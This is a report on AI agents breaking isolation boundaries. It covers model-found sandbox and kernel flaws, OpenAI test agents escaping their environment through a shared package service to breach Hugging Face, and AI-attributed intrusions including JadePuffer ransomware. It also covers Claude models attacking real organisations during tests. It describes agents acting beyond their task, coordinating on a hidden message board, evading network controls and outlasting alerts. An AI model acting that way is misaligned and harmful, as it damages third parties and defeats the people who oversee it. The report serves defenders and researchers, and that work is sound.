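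Three conditions made the test easier than a real attack. First, a setup error gave the agents more initial access than AISI intended. The success rate alone doesn't show how much the extra access helped them.

Second, OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get around those safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can still reword a refused request and try again, but OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, so an attacker who keeps trying could lose the account.

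Third, no security team was defending the network. Even the fastest run lasted more than five hours, which would have given an alert team time to respond. Separate tests suggest that the models have improved less at avoiding detection than at breaking in. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94%, but on evasion they scored 52% and 51%. A provider that monitors its network therefore still has an advantage that Zero Energy didn't measure.

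Running these tests is itself risky. An OpenAI test led to the intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026, and AISI paused its highest-risk tests after its agents acted against real people outside their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute resumed most testing around the start of October, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access.

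### Flaws that AI systems have found in isolation software

In SandboxEscapeBench, the researchers supplied the weaknesses. AI developers have also asked their models to find new ones in real software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this. Each copy of the model worked in its own container with a program's source code and looked for a flaw, usually starting from a different file than the other copies. Another copy then checked whether the reported flaw was real and important.

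One of their findings was a flaw in a virtual-machine monitor, the program that runs a virtual machine and imitates its devices. Its developers used a memory-safe language, which prevents many dangerous errors. But code that deals with hardware has to bypass some of that protection, and the flaw was in such code. It let a guest write to the memory of the monitor's process on the host. An attacker could easily have used this to cause a crash, but Mythos Preview could not turn it into a working escape. The flaw had no patch at the time, so Anthropic didn't name the product.

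On the same day, 7 April, AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) announced a flaw in Firecracker that Anthropic had reported. A tenant with administrator rights in a guest could crash Firecracker or, under further conditions, possibly run code on the host. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), an entry in a vulnerability database, rates the flaw high severity, at 8.7 out of 10. This may be the unnamed flaw, but AWS's bulletin doesn't link the two.

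The Firecracker flaw was in its PCI support, which the original designers had left out and later versions offered as an option to improve speed. AWS fixed the flaw in versions 1.14.4 and 1.15.1 and said that none of its own services were affected. Operators who had left PCI off, which was the default, were safe. The case supports the original decision to leave PCI out, because adding it later undid some of the security benefit.

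Mythos Preview had more success with the Linux kernel. In nearly a dozen cases, it combined two, three or four flaws to give an ordinary user full control of a machine. It also found kernel flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them. Carlini and colleagues attribute this failure to the kernel's layered defences.

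Anthropic (2026) publicly lists its models' findings, including two kernel flaws that it rates as high severity and a medium-severity flaw in runc. The runc flaw let a malicious image write to the host's files, much like the flaws reported in 2025. It is another sign that the runc maintainers' review after those reports did not find every dangerous case.

AI-assisted searches have also found flaws in the boundary between a virtual machine and its host. In August 2026, Vercel offered $1 million in prizes for breaking its sandboxes. Yibelo writes in *PwnEscape* that the security company pwn.ai used an automated research system to find a critical flaw in Linux's networking code within three days. According to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026), the flaw let a guest virtual machine read host memory in Vercel's live sandboxes.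 pwn.ai ran code on the host only in a laboratory. Vercel protected its own customers, warned other providers and helped coordinate the fixes.

Yibelo describes Vercel's sandboxes as better hardened than is normal in the industry, and PwnEscape didn't depend on a mistake by Vercel. The flaw was also outside the hypervisor. A guest's network traffic eventually reaches the host's kernel, so an attacker can still reach that kernel even when each tenant has a separate one. The Hacker News' *AI-Found Linux Kernel Flaw Gives Local Users Root* (2026) reports another such flaw, Vghost, which in some configurations let a guest take over QEMU, the program running its virtual machine.

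Dinaburg used OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber to escape a virtual machine three times, in progressively harder versions of one test. In the first, the agent used a kernel flaw that had been public for a few weeks. It wrote its own attack in about an hour, but the attack crashed the host and never reached the target file, so it barely counts as an escape. After Dinaburg updated the kernel, the agent escaped through networking software because the Linux distribution had not yet supplied the latest fixes for it.

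Dinaburg then rebuilt the main components from their newest source code. The agent worked for about 12 hours and escaped by combining three new flaws with one that the kernel's developers had already fixed. It had also tried to read the host's memory through hardware flaws, but found this too unreliable even though Dinaburg's machine had its protections against such flaws turned off.

This setup differed from a cloud tenant's position because the agent ran outside the virtual machine and controlled it remotely. Dinaburg chose this so that a crash inside the machine wouldn't end the test. Dinaburg also had to restart the host by hand when it locked up, which is help a cloud tenant wouldn't have. The agent also attacked Firecracker. It did not escape, but it crashed the host through kernel flaws that already had fixes.

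| Component | Found with | Severity | What it allowed | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed virtual-machine monitor | Claude Mythos Preview | Not published | Writing to a host process's memory | None by 7 April 2026 |
| Firecracker, optional PCI support | Reported by Anthropic | High | A crash, or possibly running code on the host | Versions 1.14.4 and 1.15.1 |
| Linux kernel, two flaws | Claude models | High | An ordinary user gaining full control | Anthropic has published the details |
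| runc | Claude models | Medium | Writing to the host's files | Anthropic has published the details |
| Linux kernel, PwnEscape | pwn.ai's automated system | Critical | Reading host memory; host control in a laboratory | Coordinated across providers |
| KVM, QEMU and libslirp (a networking library) | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Not rated | Together, escape from an ordinary virtual machine | KVM fixed by August 2026; reports sent for the other two |

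### What a new flaw costs

The cost of a successful run can understate the cost of finding a flaw when most runs fail. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a strong reputation for security, in a run that cost less than $50. But Anthropic had paid just under $20,000 for about a thousand runs and couldn't have known in advance which one would succeed. Those runs also found several dozen other flaws, so the average cost per finding was a few hundred dollars, compared with about $1,270 per validated flaw in OpenAI's search of Linux.

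On Zero Energy, by contrast, every GPT-6.2 Astra run succeeded, so the $168 median was close to the price of a success. An attacker may save the most by using AI to turn a flaw into working attack code, which used to take a specialist weeks. Carlini and colleagues report that penetration testers estimated they would need weeks to write some attacks that Mythos Preview wrote in hours.

These prices don't include pay for the people who designed the tests or the cost of replacing closed accounts. Even if those added a few hundred dollars per attempt, a new escape from a widely used platform would be cheap compared with what an attacker could steal.

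### Assumptions 1 and 2

Assumption 1 is that escape flaws are rare and hard to find. The evidence now contradicts this for plain containers and for ordinary virtual machines built from general-purpose software. AI systems have found serious flaws in runc, QEMU and the Linux kernel, all of which people had already examined closely.

The assumption holds up better for isolation software with little code to attack. Dinaburg's agent couldn't escape Firecracker, and the serious flaw Anthropic reported affected only an optional part. But one failed attempt with an older model is weak evidence, and Dinaburg thinks the agent might have succeeded with more time. PwnEscape also shows that the host's kernel can be vulnerable even when the sandbox is secure.

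Finding a flaw is still easier than exploiting it, but the difference is shrinking. Anthropic gave two of its models a set of known Firefox flaws to exploit. Opus 4.6 produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic worried more about this ability to turn flaws into complete attacks than about the ability to find them. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws but could not break into fully hardened targets.

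OpenAI's assessment seems less reassuring. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if it can create working zero-day attacks against many hardened real-world systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a simple instruction. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that level and that it found exploitable zero-days in browsers and operating systems. Irregular and OpenAI may mean different things by "hardened", and providers would be unwise to rely on the more reassuring meaning.

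Assumption 2, that patches arrive before exploitation, depends more on known flaws. The best models can now exploit many of these reliably. From a list of 100 Linux flaws published in 2024 and 2025, Mythos Preview selected 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working attacks for more than half of them. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test that uses known flaws, but noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that it scored only 39.0% on a version built from flaws of the previous three months. The older flaws may have been in its training data, or the recent ones may be harder. The lower score is more relevant to this assumption because operators are still patching recent flaws. It is still dangerously high, since an attacker needs only one working attack.

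AI can help defenders find the same flaws first, as Anthropic did with Firecracker. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as earlier automated testing tools did, but they expect a difficult transition. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source developers and knew of patches for 629, about 12%. Many reports were probably recent, and some sent without an independent check may have been mistaken, but the backlog suggests that developers can't yet fix flaws as quickly as AI can find them.

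Providers also have to install fixes on their machines. A deadline like Modal's 24 hours for critical flaws helps only if someone recognises the flaw as critical. In Dinaburg's second escape, the agent combined a publicly listed flaw with another that the developers had fixed without labelling it as a security problem. A provider that prioritised only labelled security fixes could have met every deadline and still been exposed to the second flaw.

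## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, datasets and small applications. Nobody had told them to, but they were taking a test of hacking ability and had worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers. They left OpenAI's test environment through a shared package service, then took over an application that one of Modal's customers had left open to the public. From there they entered Hugging Face through the workers that process users' datasets.

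Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July, according to the extract from its timeline in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers. The agents went from running code on one worker to having administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

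### Who wrote the accounts

Most of the evidence comes from the companies involved. Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had attacked it, and a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. OpenAI published its report on 26 August. Modal issued a short statement about its part in the incident.

On the same day as OpenAI's report, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page review that concentrated on how the agents worked together. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, which leaves out all three of OpenAI's main alerts. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the reviewers spent six days on OpenAI's premises.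 OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its key findings.

The companies' accounts support each other on the main point. Before OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's investigators had found the address of OpenAI's package service in their evidence, along with an outside account the agents had used for storage. Some details differ. According to OpenAI's chronology, the agents first ran code in the Modal customer's application at 08:30 UTC on 9 July, but noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts their first administrator-level commands there at 04:01.

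The intrusion is a single case, and it didn't include an attack by one paying cloud customer on another. The agents started inside OpenAI's research systems. But they met the same kinds of boundaries that shared clouds use, and they tested every assumption except the one about hardware leaks.

### The test and the models

The test, ExploitGym, asks an agent to find software flaws and write working attacks on them. In OpenAI's runs, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and the test's creators say some may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. The longer an agent worked on a task, the more likely it was to start probing its surroundings.

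An internal OpenAI research model did most of the hacking. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never meant to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, played a smaller part. One of its agents ran code on a Hugging Face worker, which was the central step of the attack, but only after other agents had found the method.

OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests to measure the models' full ability. In later experiments, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products made the models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test. That result is about agents that stray from their task and doesn't show how well the same safeguards would stop a customer who asks for an attack. Someone running a downloaded model would face no such filters.

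### Out of OpenAI's test environment

OpenAI ran the agents in containers with no direct connection to the internet. The agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them an internal copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package service, which could fetch packages from outside. Many agents used the same login for it.

Agents had been misusing this service for weeks. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that couldn't find a file left a note in the service asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found the note and left their own, and the service became a message board. This required no hacking, because the shared login let agents store files. Axios reports that thousands of agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

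On 26 May, some agents used a flaw in the service to reach the internet, and on 26 June they used another to take administrator control of the service. OpenAI took it offline on 5 July and rebuilt it, removing the shared login from new jobs and blocking the vulnerable parts. But agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online and a day after OpenAI restarted its hacking tests.

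On 9 July, two agents separately broke out of their containers and gained root on the virtual machine around them. One tried to connect directly to the internet, but OpenAI's network rules blocked it. It then went through the package service. OpenAI doesn't report that either agent broke out of the virtual machine during this stage. Neither needed to do so to reach the internet, because the package service had an outside connection and every agent could reach it.

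Horatau (2026) argues in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* that the intrusion was more a failure of security operations than a demonstration of AI ability. Security engineers have long assumed that any sandbox will eventually fail, and OpenAI had connected its isolated agents to a shared component with network access. This criticism is fair, but a small team of human testers in the same environment would probably not have found several unknown flaws in the package service within about seven weeks while also working on hundreds of other tasks. JFrog later fixed the flaws, and its release notes credit OpenAI's staff with eight of them (Willison, 2026).

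### Through a Modal customer's application

The agents next targeted an application that one of Modal's customers had published for CyberGym, another test of hacking ability. The application compiled and ran code for anyone on the internet without requiring a login. The agents gained root inside the customer's container and used it as a base for the rest of the campaign.

Modal says that its platform and isolation "were not compromised in any way" and that the intrusion affected no other customer's workloads. It adds that customers have to choose to accept visitors who haven't logged in. Modal has an interest in saying that its isolation held, but OpenAI agrees that its agents stayed inside the customer's container, though its report also quotes Modal's assurance.

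None of the accounts describes the agents trying to escape from Modal's sandbox, so the fact that it held is only weak evidence that it is strong. The container already gave the agents what they needed, a place to run code with an outside connection. It would have been much less useful as a base if the customer had required a login or limited outbound access, which Modal leaves open by default. Modal now recommends both measures for anything open to the public.

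This part of the case resembles an ordinary workload hijacking in an account that routinely ran strangers' code. A provider looking for suspicious new customers would not have found any.

### Inside Hugging Face

On 10 July, an agent found 14 working credentials belonging to Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them on the message board. The agents therefore didn't have to open new accounts, which Hugging Face might have noticed. The next day, they uploaded a malicious dataset that caused one of Hugging Face's workers to expose its secrets, including production credentials. At 16:07 UTC, another malicious dataset caused a worker to run the agents' commands for the first time.

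Hugging Face's workers process datasets from many users, so the company had to assume that some would be hostile. The workers' containers protected less than they could have, because the workers held credentials that were useful outside them. Agents could also obtain temporary credentials for the machine a worker ran on. Wiz's researchers had earlier used much the same route, but according to noze, Hugging Face blocked it across the whole cluster only after the July intrusion.

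The most damaging credential belonged to a shared connector, a service account that Hugging Face used to manage access to its clusters. Someone had mistakenly given this account the highest administrator rights. According to noze, an agent obtained the credential at 22:43 UTC on 11 July, less than seven hours after the first command. OpenAI says this happened closer to midnight and describes the resulting access to one cluster as read-only. In the early hours of 12 July, agents created a privileged workload in another cluster.

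Other stolen keys let the agents create their own valid login tokens and join Hugging Face's private network, where noze says they could reach 181 devices. They downloaded four private code repositories. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also concludes that once the agents could run code, they relied mostly on exposed service credentials.

Customers suffered little damage. The agents opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected to the tests they were trying to pass, and some records of searches on the dataset service. Hugging Face found no effect on any other customer's models, datasets, applications or packages. The agents also gained the ability to change Hugging Face's source code. They altered one private repository and proposed a further change to it, but neither change reached a published product.

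Dubach warns against reading too much into such findings in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Some data may have left even if the logs investigators reviewed show no bulk copying, and OpenAI reports that agents downloaded a 731-megabyte private file. The small number of customers affected may also reflect the agents' goal more than Hugging Face's defences. The agents were looking for the answers to a test, and they already had administrative access to several clusters by the time they got them. An agent looking for customers' data could have done far more harm with the same access.

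### Which boundaries held

| Boundary | Result | What the agents reached | Assumption involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test containers | Failed | Root on the surrounding virtual machine, in two separate runs | 1: escape flaws are rare |
| OpenAI's network rules | Blocked a direct connection but not the route through the package service | The public internet | 4: shared services are out of reach |
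| Modal's isolation | Held, according to Modal; no account describes an attempt to break it | One customer's container, through the customer's open application | 1, but barely tested |
| Hugging Face's dataset workers | Failed | Code running on 41 workers, and the secrets they held | 4 |
| Hugging Face's clusters | Failed, though they refused some requests | Administrative access across several clusters, and root on at least one machine | 4 |
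| Hugging Face's credential stores | Failed | Keys for cloud accounts, source code, staff messaging and the private network | 4 |

Hugging Face's permissions stopped some attempts. A GPT-5.6 agent used one machine's temporary credentials to read information about that machine and the workload on it. It then tried to list the rest of the cluster and read the cluster's stored secrets, but Hugging Face's controls denied both requests. These limits gave little protection because another agent had a login token from a worker's service account with broader permissions, including permission to read the connector's credential.

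OpenAI's rebuilt package service also rejected some requests. On 9 July, agents tried and failed to regain administrator rights over it, but by 13 July they had found another flaw in the service and succeeded. A human attacker might have good reason to move to an easier target after four days of failure, but the agents had no easier target, and further attempts took little effort.

According to noze's summary, the agents sped up once they had a way in, from 1,135 recovered actions on 10 July, when they were mostly looking around, to 7,677 on 11 July, or about one every 11 seconds. A person could not keep up that pace for 24 hours while also reading the results. Hugging Face judged that a capable human could have found the same weaknesses. But an attacker could now try more routes and replace failed ones more quickly.

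The intrusion is stronger evidence against assumption 4 than against assumption 1. The agents discovered new flaws, but an over-privileged account and secrets accessible to a worker let them use one compromised worker to compromise several clusters. Many organisations make similar mistakes, which a person might take weeks to find and combine.

### How long each company took to respond

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. Around 26 May, an internal team saw that an agent was using the message board and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning on the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package service both as a message board and as a way into other systems. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run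 was unnecessary.

The agents then used the package service so heavily that it crashed late on 4 July. An alert on 5 July led responders to an unauthorised administrator account and clear signs that the agents had controlled the service. This time they took the service offline. But incident response leaders still didn't understand that agents were coordinating through it, even though responders had identified the message board eight days earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

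Several security tools at Hugging Face collected useful evidence of parts of the intrusion before anyone responded to it. According to SANS, a security training organisation, each of the agents' early probes was too minor to trigger an alarm. TechTrenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* says that Hugging Face's system connected the signals but failed to alert the on-call team. noze gives a slightly different account, in which nobody combined the signals while the attack was running.

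Hugging Face found the intrusion with help from a language model that sorts security alerts. Its staff cut the agents' network access on 13 July, and the agents' last recovered action was at 14:14 UTC that day. By then, the agents had been running commands on its workers for about 46 hours, mostly over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

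Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI read the announcement and asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's report dates the inquiry to 17 July, while *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates it to 16 July.

Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents were still active inside OpenAI's own systems. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity around the package service. Agents from a new run had found a key that earlier agents had stolen and left in a readable part of the service, and they used it to regain administrator access. By 14:43 they were reading 956 secrets from the cloud storage where OpenAI kept credentials. At 15:59 they escaped from a container to its host machine through a publicly known Linux kernel flaw that OpenAI had not yet patched there. They then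 took control of the cluster.

OpenAI's responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. The episode contradicts assumption 2, because the agents exploited a published flaw before the patch reached the machine. It also contradicts assumption 6, because the agents did most of the damage after the alarm. All three of OpenAI's main alerts, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, fell on a weekend.

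OpenAI's staff realised on 20 July, a week after the intrusion at Hugging Face ended, that OpenAI's agents were responsible. They had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files and contacted Hugging Face to have them replaced. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own intrusion. OpenAI announced its part in the attack on 21 July.

For most of that week, Hugging Face knew what the intruder had done but not where it came from, while OpenAI knew that its agents had misbehaved but not where they had gone. The agents could combine what they learned at several companies on one message board, but Hugging Face and OpenAI connected their investigations only when one asked the other to cancel some passwords.

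### Hosted models that refused to help

Investigating the attack was too much work for people alone. Hugging Face had to explain more than 17,000 events, and SANS notes that these included agents' rambling notes and test code that looked like malware. The agents had also encoded much of their traffic. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators later recovered.

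Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with leading commercial models, which meant sending them large amounts of real attack code. The models' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to noze, the models were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. The company says this let it finish the analysis in hours rather than the usual days.

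Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the logs inside the company. Hugging Face doesn't treat the refusals as an argument against safety filters, and it told the AI companies concerned about its experience. It advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. This may be expensive for a small provider, but discovering the problem during an attack would probably cost more.

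The refusals add to the problems with assumption 6, because responders who can't quickly work out which credentials an intruder has taken don't know which ones to cancel first. The refusals don't explain the slow response at either company. Hugging Face encountered them while analysing the logs, and OpenAI's delays had other causes.

### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July, OpenAI required all workloads in the affected research environment to run in microVMs and at first blocked all their outbound access. It also cut them off from the package service, which it later removed from the environment. Responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 parts of the service that agents had used for messages. By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model.

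Of these measures, cutting off the package service and outbound access would have done the most to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were already inside a virtual machine on 9 July and got out through the network without having to break it. MicroVMs would help more against an agent that attacks its host's kernel. But the escape on 19 July started in a container belonging to the package service, so stronger isolation around the agents' own workloads might not have stopped it either.

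OpenAI's longer-term design bars its riskiest workloads from reaching the internet, either directly or through another service, except for a cache of web content that some tasks need. Separate network controls at the sandbox and the cluster enforce these limits, and OpenAI says it has added controls to keep a compromised workload from changing them. The cache is still a shared service with an outside connection, so it will need the same scrutiny that the package service should have had.

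OpenAI has also expanded its use of software that monitors models' written reasoning and actions. The company says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident, and a new kind of misbehaviour might be harder to detect. An earlier alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it, and they had already seen two alerts and let the tests continue or restart.

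OpenAI's new rule for responding to alerts may therefore matter more. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If responders can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. On 19 July, a pause one hour after the alert would have come an hour and 40 minutes before the agents began reading the stored secrets. OpenAI is also building a system to stop a test automatically when nobody responds to an alert. A cloud provider would find such a rule harder to adopt, because the work it paused would usually belong to a paying customer.

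## Other intrusions attributed to AI agents

OpenAI could trace the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents because it had records of what they did. Investigators of most other intrusions see only the attacked machines, so they have to infer from the attacker's behaviour whether a language model was in control. Most of the cases below come from Sysdig, a company that sells cloud security software.

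### Two intrusions through marimo notebooks

marimo is an open-source program for running coding notebooks. A flaw in older versions let anyone who could connect to a notebook run commands on its machine without logging in. On 10 May 2026, an attacker used this flaw and went on to copy an internal database that the notebook had no direct connection to.

*AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) describes how the attacker reached the database. The attacker used two cloud credentials from the notebook's machine to fetch a login key from Amazon's service for storing secrets, then used the key to log in to a gateway server that could reach the database. The work on the gateway, including copying the database, took 113 seconds. Earlier, the attacker had sent Amazon 12 requests in 22 seconds from 11 different network addresses, which makes the requests harder to link to each other.

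Clark says the whole intrusion took under an hour, but the published timeline runs to about 69 minutes, and The Hacker News gives "a little over an hour". For 48 of those minutes, the attacker had left the notebook but had not yet used the credentials. Everything after that took less than six minutes. The pause may mean that a person stepped in, but a queue or a fault in the attacker's software could also have caused it.

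Clark, who directs Sysdig's threat research, attributes only the later stages of the intrusion to an AI agent and cites four signs. One command included a note in Chinese meaning "See what else we can do". The attacker formatted its output for software to read, and took passwords and names from one step to use in the next. It also seemed to guess which tables the database would contain. The last sign is weaker than Clark suggests, because the attacker had listed the tables eight seconds earlier and could have read their names. Clark accepts that a careful script could show some of these signs but doubts that it would show them all.

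The target may have been a *decoy*, a machine that researchers leave exposed to attract attackers. Clark doesn't say whether it was, but Sysdig had run marimo decoys in April, and it had detailed records from several of the systems involved in May. If so, Sysdig had planted the credentials, and the case would show how fast an agent can use one credential to find the next, but not how often real companies leave credentials that can be linked this way.

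A different attacker used the same flaw on 29 May and tried to get out of the notebook's container. *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane* (Clark, 2026) reports that the agent first checked for several ways out, including a kernel flaw that was unavailable. It then found that the container could reach the management interface of Docker, the software running the containers. Anyone who can use that interface controls the host. The agent read the host's password file and login keys, and used the container's Kubernetes credential to read passwords and cloud keys stored in the cluster. Clark describes the passwords and keys taken from the cluster as its entire store of secrets, but the recorded activity covers only one section of the cluster.

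The evidence for an agent is stronger here, partly because the attacker followed an instruction hidden in an error message as a trap. A person would probably have overlooked the instruction, and a simple scanner would not have understood it, so a model must have been reading the responses. A person could still have been supervising the model. The trap also implies that Sysdig controlled the target, so the target was probably a decoy too.

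Both May intrusions tested assumption 4, that a tenant cannot reach stored credentials and management systems. Once inside, neither attacker needed a previously unknown flaw. An operator could have prevented the second escape by keeping Docker's interface out of the container, and protected the cluster's secrets by giving the container's credential fewer permissions.

### How soon attackers used the flaw

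marimo's developers disclosed the flaw on 8 April. Sysdig's *Marimo OSS Python Notebook RCE* (2026) dates the first recorded attack to 9 hours and 41 minutes later. Nobody had published attack code, but the announcement contained enough detail for an attacker to work out the rest. Sysdig recorded the attack on one of its decoys, which it had set up only after the disclosure, so attackers may have reached other notebooks sooner.

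This attacker seems to have been a person. They wandered around the file system, mistyped a command, and paused for several minutes between visits. They still stole the decoy's fake credentials during a visit that lasted less than three minutes. Sysdig suggests that attackers are using AI to turn vulnerability announcements into working attacks, but its only evidence in this case is the speed.

Assumption 2, that patches arrive before exploitation, was therefore already weak against human attackers. Sysdig cites a tracking project that found that, by 2023, attackers were using 44% of exploited flaws within a day of disclosure. A 24-hour deadline like Modal's would have been too late for this flaw. Agents could make the problem worse by increasing the number of attacks. In the first 12 hours, 125 other network addresses scanned or probed the decoys without exploiting the flaw. Having an agent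 follow up each of those visits would take little effort.

### JadePuffer

*Ransomware* attackers encrypt a victim's data and demand payment to restore it. In July 2026, Sysdig announced what it believed was the first ransomware attack that a language model had carried out from start to finish. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) is named after the operator behind the attack.

The agent entered through Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI applications, using a flaw that had been public for more than a year. It collected credentials there, then attacked a separate machine, which Clark describes as a victim's production database server. It encrypted 1,342 records of software settings, deleted the originals, left a ransom note and began deleting whole databases. It never saved the encryption key, so the victim could not have recovered the settings by paying.

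Most of the weaknesses the agent tried to exploit were old, including an authentication flaw from 2021 and a default signing key that had been public since 2020. The key did not work because the victim had changed it. The agent also had an administrator's password for the database, and Clark doesn't know where it came from. The agent spent about eight minutes looking for a way from the database to the host beneath it, but Clark reports no escape.

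Sysdig argues that the attacker was an AI agent, based on more than 600 pieces of code that the attacker sent. Many contained notes explaining the purpose of each step and why one database was worth more than another. These notes show that a model wrote the code, but a person could have been choosing when to run it. The speed of the corrections is better evidence of an agent. After a failed login, the agent identified a likely cause and sent a working fix within 31 seconds. It made similar corrections after other errors, each specific to the error. The agent also responded to text someone had planted for it to read, which suggests that the Langflow machine was a decoy even if the database server was not.

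The attacker later returned to the same Langflow machine, this time with a ready-made program for encrypting AI models and training data. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) reports that the agent tried and failed to download the program into the container. It then spent a little over five minutes writing and revising scripts until it could run commands on the host. As in the 29 May case, the container had access to Docker's management interface, so the agent did not have to break the isolation boundary.

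Clark doesn't report whether the program encrypted anything. The damage could have been expensive on a real host, since Sysdig estimates that replacing one customised model costs $75,000 to $500,000. But the machine still had the same flaw after Sysdig published its first report, which is another reason to think it was a decoy.

### How much the agent did by itself

*AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says* (Constantin, 2026) describes JadePuffer as an attack with "no human at the keyboard". Aaron Walton of the security company Expel objected to this kind of coverage. *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) quotes him as saying that a person was directing the model and appeared unskilled, since they had let it encrypt data without keeping the key. Walton worried that people would blame the AI and forget its operator, or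 would believe that the AI in such attacks already chooses its own targets.

Walton also thought the ransom note's payment address was a mistake, made because the operator had not supplied one. Clark is less certain. The address is a standard example in Bitcoin's documentation, so the model could have reproduced it from its training data. But it is also a working address that has received about 46 bitcoin. Sysdig couldn't see the agent's instructions, so it can't tell whether the operator chose the address.

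Sysdig and Expel disagree less on the main point than the headlines suggest. In an interview quoted in HSToday's *The ‘First’ AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin*, Clark said a person had chosen the victim and set up the servers behind the attack. ITPro's *It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading* adds that the person had found the initial credentials. The show notes for the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *JADEPUFFER* (2026), an episode with Clark as a guest, refer to "the direction of a threat actor" and call the case "one of the first".

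A person planned the operation and an agent carried it out. During an attack, the agent's role matters more to a cloud provider, because the agent determines how fast the attack proceeds once it is inside. The person's role limits the number of attacks, because an operator who has to find a victim and a password each time can't attack thousands of customers at once, however fast the agent works.

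### Anthropic's review of its own tests

After OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic searched its records for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model broke into a real organisation's systems. Four of the six affected the same organisation, so there were three incidents.

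The models were taking hacking tests in an environment supplied by Irregular, an outside evaluator. They were told that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. None of the models had to escape from the test environment, and they used simple weaknesses, such as poor passwords and services that required no login.

In the first incident, Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real website. It found the real company, stole credentials and gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model recognised that the system was real and kept going.

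In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public store for Python packages. It needed an account to do this, so the case is relevant to assumption 5, that abusive accounts are costly to open. The model first tried to get a phone number to register an email address, but it found neither a free number nor money to pay for one. It then found an email provider that didn't require a number. The checks delayed the model but did not stop it. A cloud provider that asks for a payment card would have been harder to get past than PyPI, which is free. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model stole the company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems.
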